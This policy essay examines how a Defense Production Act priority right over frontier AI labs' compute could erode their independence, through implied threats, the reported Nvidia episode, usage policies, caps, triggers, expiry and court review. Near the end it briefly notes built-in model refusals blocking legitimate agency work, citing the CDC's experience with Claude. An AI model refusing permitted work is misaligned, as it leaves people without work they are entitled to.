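A priority right could reduce a lab's freedom to refuse work, set its own safety rules and criticize officials without losing something it needs, even if the government never uses that right. The lab can charge the government for displaced chips, but it cannot easily put a price on this independence.

### Leverage without an order

In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) observed, without meaning it as a criticism, that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. His example was the Biden administration, which seems to have got most of what it wanted on vaccine production by consulting companies and rating contracts, without using the allocation power.

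Officials can use the same leverage for worse reasons. Rozenshtein argued during the Anthropic dispute that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat could be enough to change the company's behavior. Legal uncertainty may even help the official, since the company cannot count on winning either. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other firms what the government was willing to do.

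Suppose an official hints that the government may need a lab's whole site for a month. At the largest hourly gap in the earlier cost estimates, such an order would cost the lab $792 million. If its managers see a 10 percent chance that the hint becomes an order, they could rationally make concessions worth up to $79 million to avoid it. The official loses nothing by hinting, and because no order exists, a judge has nothing to review.

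Security support would add to the pressure. A lab that had moved its weights to a secure site paid for by the government would also worry about losing the site, even if officials never mentioned it.

### The Nvidia episode

Nvidia may have come close to receiving such a threat in November 2026. Jensen Huang, its longtime chief executive, resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal that also raised questions about Chinese spying. The board reinstated him on November 23.

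Three days later, the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage to get Huang reinstated. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* pointed out that the Act does not let the president choose a company's managers. But an administration official told the Washington Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects.

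The Pentagon denied the Post's account. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) reports that a defense official said the conversations "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg or Emil Michael had made such a proposal. Even if the Post was right, it is unclear whether anyone on Nvidia's board heard about the idea before voting.

The White House's wider involvement is not in dispute. President Trump said he had "convinced" the board, and PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward* (2026) quotes him as saying it did "what we wanted them to do." Vice President Vance reportedly helped assure the directors that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat. Senators from both parties demanded to know what officials had told the board.

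The evidence that officials considered using the Act is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they influenced who runs the company. Still, the reported idea would worry a lab because the order could have looked routine. A rated order for military chips is normally lawful, so Nvidia would have had to prove that officials had an improper motive. Anthropic found it easier to prove retaliation because officials had attacked it in public.

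### What a lab could give up

A priority right would make a lab's usage policy harder to enforce. OpenAI said it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls this freedom to terminate the only way to make the government comply. A priority right takes that freedom away during an activation, when a lab is most likely to want it. A lab that suspected officials of misusing its model would have to keep serving them or risk defying a rated order, unless its agreement let it stop.

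The right could also affect safety decisions. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that because a lab builds safety into a model through training, removing the safeguards produces a different system whose behavior is hard to predict. An emergency would leave little time to test it. Even under milder pressure, a lab might pause safety experiments first during an activation because no customer would notice. A lab that needed the government's goodwill might also train fewer refusals into its next model without being asked.

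An order might also free a lab from state law. In 2026 the Energy Department, relying on a Justice Department opinion, issued a Title I order to the oil company Sable. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), Sable asked a federal court to declare that the order exempted it from state law. Baker had raised this question in 2021, noting that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants one law to override others. If courts accepted Sable's argument, a lab that disliked a state's AI safety law might welcome a federal order.

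Foreign customers might see a lab with a priority agreement as an arm of the US government. Duffy argues that American technology companies depend on the world trusting that they are free from government influence. She notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A company running a downloaded model on its own machines cannot lose access to it if the US government activates a priority agreement. But Chinese models are also much cheaper, so the download figures are weak evidence that customers distrust Washington.

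The priority right would also give more power to whoever controls the executive branch. A government that wanted to search millions of private messages for its critics once needed many analysts, some of whom might refuse or talk to reporters. A capable model could do much of the reading. Standing claims on several labs would make that capacity more dependable, and each president would pass them on to the next. People tend to notice this danger when the other party is in power. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called President Biden's AI reporting requirement "overreach," although it was far milder than what Hegseth threatened.

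The power a priority claim adds depends on what the government can already buy. If several labs accept "any lawful use," a claim on one more lab adds little. A claim matters much more if the best model belongs to a lab that would otherwise refuse, or if every frontier lab has signed an agreement limiting use.

### Why a lab might accept it anyway

A lab's independence also gives it power. Unelected executives write its usage policy and can change it for commercial reasons. Lee and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Anthropic, acknowledge that private companies do not normally decide what the military may lawfully do. Congress, the courts and the chain of command do that. If the country is attacked, voters will hold the president responsible rather than the lab.

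I think this argument is convincing about who should decide, but less convincing about whether current law restrains officials enough.

 

Amodei complained that surveillance law predates what AI can do. Duffy and Rozenshtein both conclude that Congress should write the rules for military AI, so that neither a lab nor the Pentagon sets them alone. Until Congress does, only existing law will restrain misuse of a lab's models if the lab gives up its own limits.

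Ratings also cause few problems for ordinary defense suppliers, and for most they seem to be little more than a scheduling rule. Baker put the Pentagon's use of the DO rating at about 300,000 contracts a year and found "a surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside foreign investment reviews. Most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

This is good evidence that priority alone does not take away a company's independence. It applies less well to a frontier lab, because most rated suppliers want military business and the government does not ask a radio manufacturer, for example, to drop rules on how the Army uses its radios. The lack of lawsuits may also partly reflect companies' reluctance to sue their biggest customer.

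A lab might also be safer with agreed terms than under Title I alone, where Baker calls the wording of the allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking." An agreement with a cap and a list of permitted uses gives both sides, and any judge, definite terms to refer to. But the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's restrictions before it demanded their removal. Written terms probably protect a lab better against overreach by mid-level officials than against a determined president.

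### How far the Act has stretched

Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." Recent uses support this. The Biden administration used the Act for fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022. The second Trump administration set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, according to Roll Call.

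Some of the timing also looks political. In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, officials appeared with Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close race, to announce money for the Constitution Pipeline. They appeared with another Republican, John McGuire, whose seat was potentially vulnerable, to announce up to $50 million for power lines. Vice President Vance announced support for a Texas refinery on a trip to campaign for the Republican Senate candidate.

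The administration says these projects improve energy security and lower prices. Congress had also given it wide discretion over the $1 billion appropriation, because budget rules kept lawmakers from including detailed directions. Places that need power lines also hold elections, so the timing does not prove that officials chose the projects to win votes.

Officials have sometimes acted without explaining their authority. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, found that the Pentagon had taken ownership stakes in key suppliers without ever stating a legal basis.

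But most of these examples involve spending, and a company can turn down a subsidy. The Sable order and the reported talk about Nvidia are more relevant to an AI lab because they involve compulsion, though Sable welcomed its order and the Pentagon denies the Nvidia story. The examples therefore support Grabow's claim about the definition of national defense better than a claim that officials routinely coerce companies.

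Defenders of the Act reply that broad use has done a lot of good. An article in the policy journal American Affairs credits the Act with speeding up production of ventilators, protective equipment and vaccines, and with helping to address baby formula shortages and restore a hurricane-damaged source of intravenous fluids. Restricting the Act to "core" security needs, as some in Congress want, could have prevented some of these uses.

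Dodge (2024) argues that the real problem is that most agencies fail to use the Act effectively. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that the offices responsible for it are often understaffed and short of expertise. An understaffed office may be less likely to abuse the Act deliberately, but it is also less able to judge whether a lab's objection is reasonable.

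The government can issue an ordinary rated order under Title I without first establishing that the market cannot deliver. American Affairs is therefore too reassuring when it argues that Title I does not give the president "a free hand" because the government must make that finding first.

Critics and defenders of the Act could agree on more than they do. Its use during the baby formula shortage is a good reason to keep it broad, but does not justify letting officials use it to settle unrelated disputes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports a strong Act, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

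### A model without its makers

A president who ignored these objections would still need people to run and improve the model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that coercion could destroy what the government wants to control.

The essay describes a scenario in which the government forces a lab to hand over its current model. Within a few months that model is no longer among the best, so the government demands the latest one and finds that it refuses some military work. The government then compels the lab to train the refusals out. The lab complies, but its staff stop working late and communicate more cautiously, and the job takes twice as long as usual.

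Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month, and the lab has to reorganize their teams. Investors start to worry about political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has already ordered. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

Some premises of this thought experiment are realistic. The Act does not cover employment contracts, and California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Many senior researchers are also rich enough to quit. jhallard points out that Meta used enormous pay packages to hire leading researchers and, as of early 2026, still had not caught up with the top labs.

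Staff refusal is a much stronger check on retraining a model than on a short activation. Running a finished model for two weeks takes some operations engineers, not the willing help of the whole research staff. If the model is already on the government's own systems, as Claude was at the Pentagon, the lab's staff may not be able to stop its use at all. A program may also continue without the staff who refuse, as the Pentagon's Maven project did with other suppliers after Google employees objected to working on it.

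The staff's leverage may also be shrinking. jhallard acknowledges that labs are trying to automate their own research and that a lab run by 15 executives would be easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. A lab that relies on its employees' consciences to prevent misuse may therefore have less protection each year.

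### Triggers and caps

A declared trigger lets officials activate the priority right only after a specified event, such as an armed attack. They would not be able to activate it to settle a dispute over a chief executive or a usage policy. Officials could evade a loosely worded trigger by relying on an old emergency declaration or by calling an ordinary shortage a threat to defense.

Changing a few words in the statute may not help much. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would delete "or appropriate" from Section 101(a), so the president could prioritize only orders deemed "necessary" for national defense. But the president would still decide what is necessary, and judges seldom second-guess that kind of judgment during a conflict. They are more willing to decide whether a law grants a power at all, as the Supreme Court did in the tariff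 case. A trigger is therefore easier to enforce if it names an event that an outsider can verify.

A cap limits how much a lab could lose from a threatened activation. At the same $11 gap, a 14-day activation of 5,000 accelerators would cost about $18 million, compared with $792 million for the whole site. A lab that saw a 10 percent chance of this activation would give up less than $2 million to avoid it, which is too little to justify weakening a usage policy.

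Officials could evade the cap by issuing a rated order for compute above it, or by ordering from the lab's cloud provider. The Act's own caps are not very firm either, because the president can waive the Title III spending limits, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes. A court could easily check whether the government had exceeded a cap of 5,000 accelerators, but it would probably award the lab money afterwards instead of stopping the order, so the penalty price for excess use matters.

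### Expiry dates and reports to Congress

Baker lists automatic expiry, which prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent, first among the Act's protections against abuse. But Congress has renewed the Act so often that the deadline seldom forces a serious review. The law firm Baker Donelson describes the two extensions of late 2025 as a sign of bipartisan support.

Officials could evade an activation's end date by starting a new activation the next day, so the agreement also needs a yearly limit. Courts would probably enforce a date more readily than any other safeguard, because it leaves little to interpret. But when the agreement expires, the lab would have to negotiate new security support with officials whose requests it may have refused.

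Reports to Congress make it harder to use the right secretly or for political favors. The Act already requires an annual report, but Baker found that it mostly covered the Pentagon's routine use, and he wanted faster and more detailed reporting in emergencies. An agency could still classify the important parts or report after the activation had ended. Courts would probably not cancel an order over a late report, so Congress would have to enforce the requirement through hearings and budgets.

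Congress can also be slow to act on what it learns. In February, four senior senators urged the Pentagon and Anthropic to keep negotiating, but Duffy notes that their letter arrived as the talks were due to end.

A threat that never becomes an order would not appear in an agency's report. In the Nvidia case, the public learned of the alleged discussions from a newspaper. The agreement could require the lab to tell the relevant committees whenever an official linked the priority right to an unrelated demand. A requirement would help because a lab that reported voluntarily might seem confrontational.

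### Outside review

Section 706 of the Act lets federal district courts hear disputes and issue injunctions, so officials are not the only judges of their own orders. Baker expected challenges on at least six grounds, including claims that an order had nothing to do with national defense, violated the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or relied on a power that had lapsed through disuse.

Courts can rule against a president in wartime. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills less than two months after he ordered it, while American troops were fighting in Korea. That was fast for a court, but it took about four times as long as a 14-day activation. A court could issue a temporary order more quickly, but the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's measure against Anthropic.

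An arbitrator with a security clearance could rule sooner. Officials might try to evade arbitration by withholding classified facts, insisting on a friendly arbitrator or ignoring the decision, so the parties should choose the arbitrator before any dispute and guarantee access to the records. If the government keeps the capacity while the arbitrator decides, a bad order may do most of its damage before the ruling, but if the government has to wait, a lab could delay help that people urgently need. The draft terms are a compromise in which listed uses continue during arbitration and unlisted ones wait.

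### Keeping the usage policy

A usage policy that stays in force restricts what officials do with a model while they have it, which a cap or an end date does not. It could keep an activation for cyber defense from turning into surveillance of Americans. But officials could evade the policy by interpreting its terms broadly or by running the model where the lab cannot see it. They could also rely on the untested "upon such conditions" clause. A judge would probably be reluctant to order the military to stop using a model during a war.

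Lee and colleagues argue that contract language alone often fails under pressure, but safeguards built into the model can hold. They report that OpenAI took a more technical approach, building protections into its system and negotiating for its staff to work alongside government personnel in classified settings. Those staff could notice a prohibited use that a distant lab would miss.

Built-in refusals can block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude, and an agency with the model's weights could train the refusals out. They also leave a decision about national defense with the lab, which is what the Pentagon objected to. Peacetime exercises could catch mistaken refusals, but they would not settle whether the lab or the government should make that decision.
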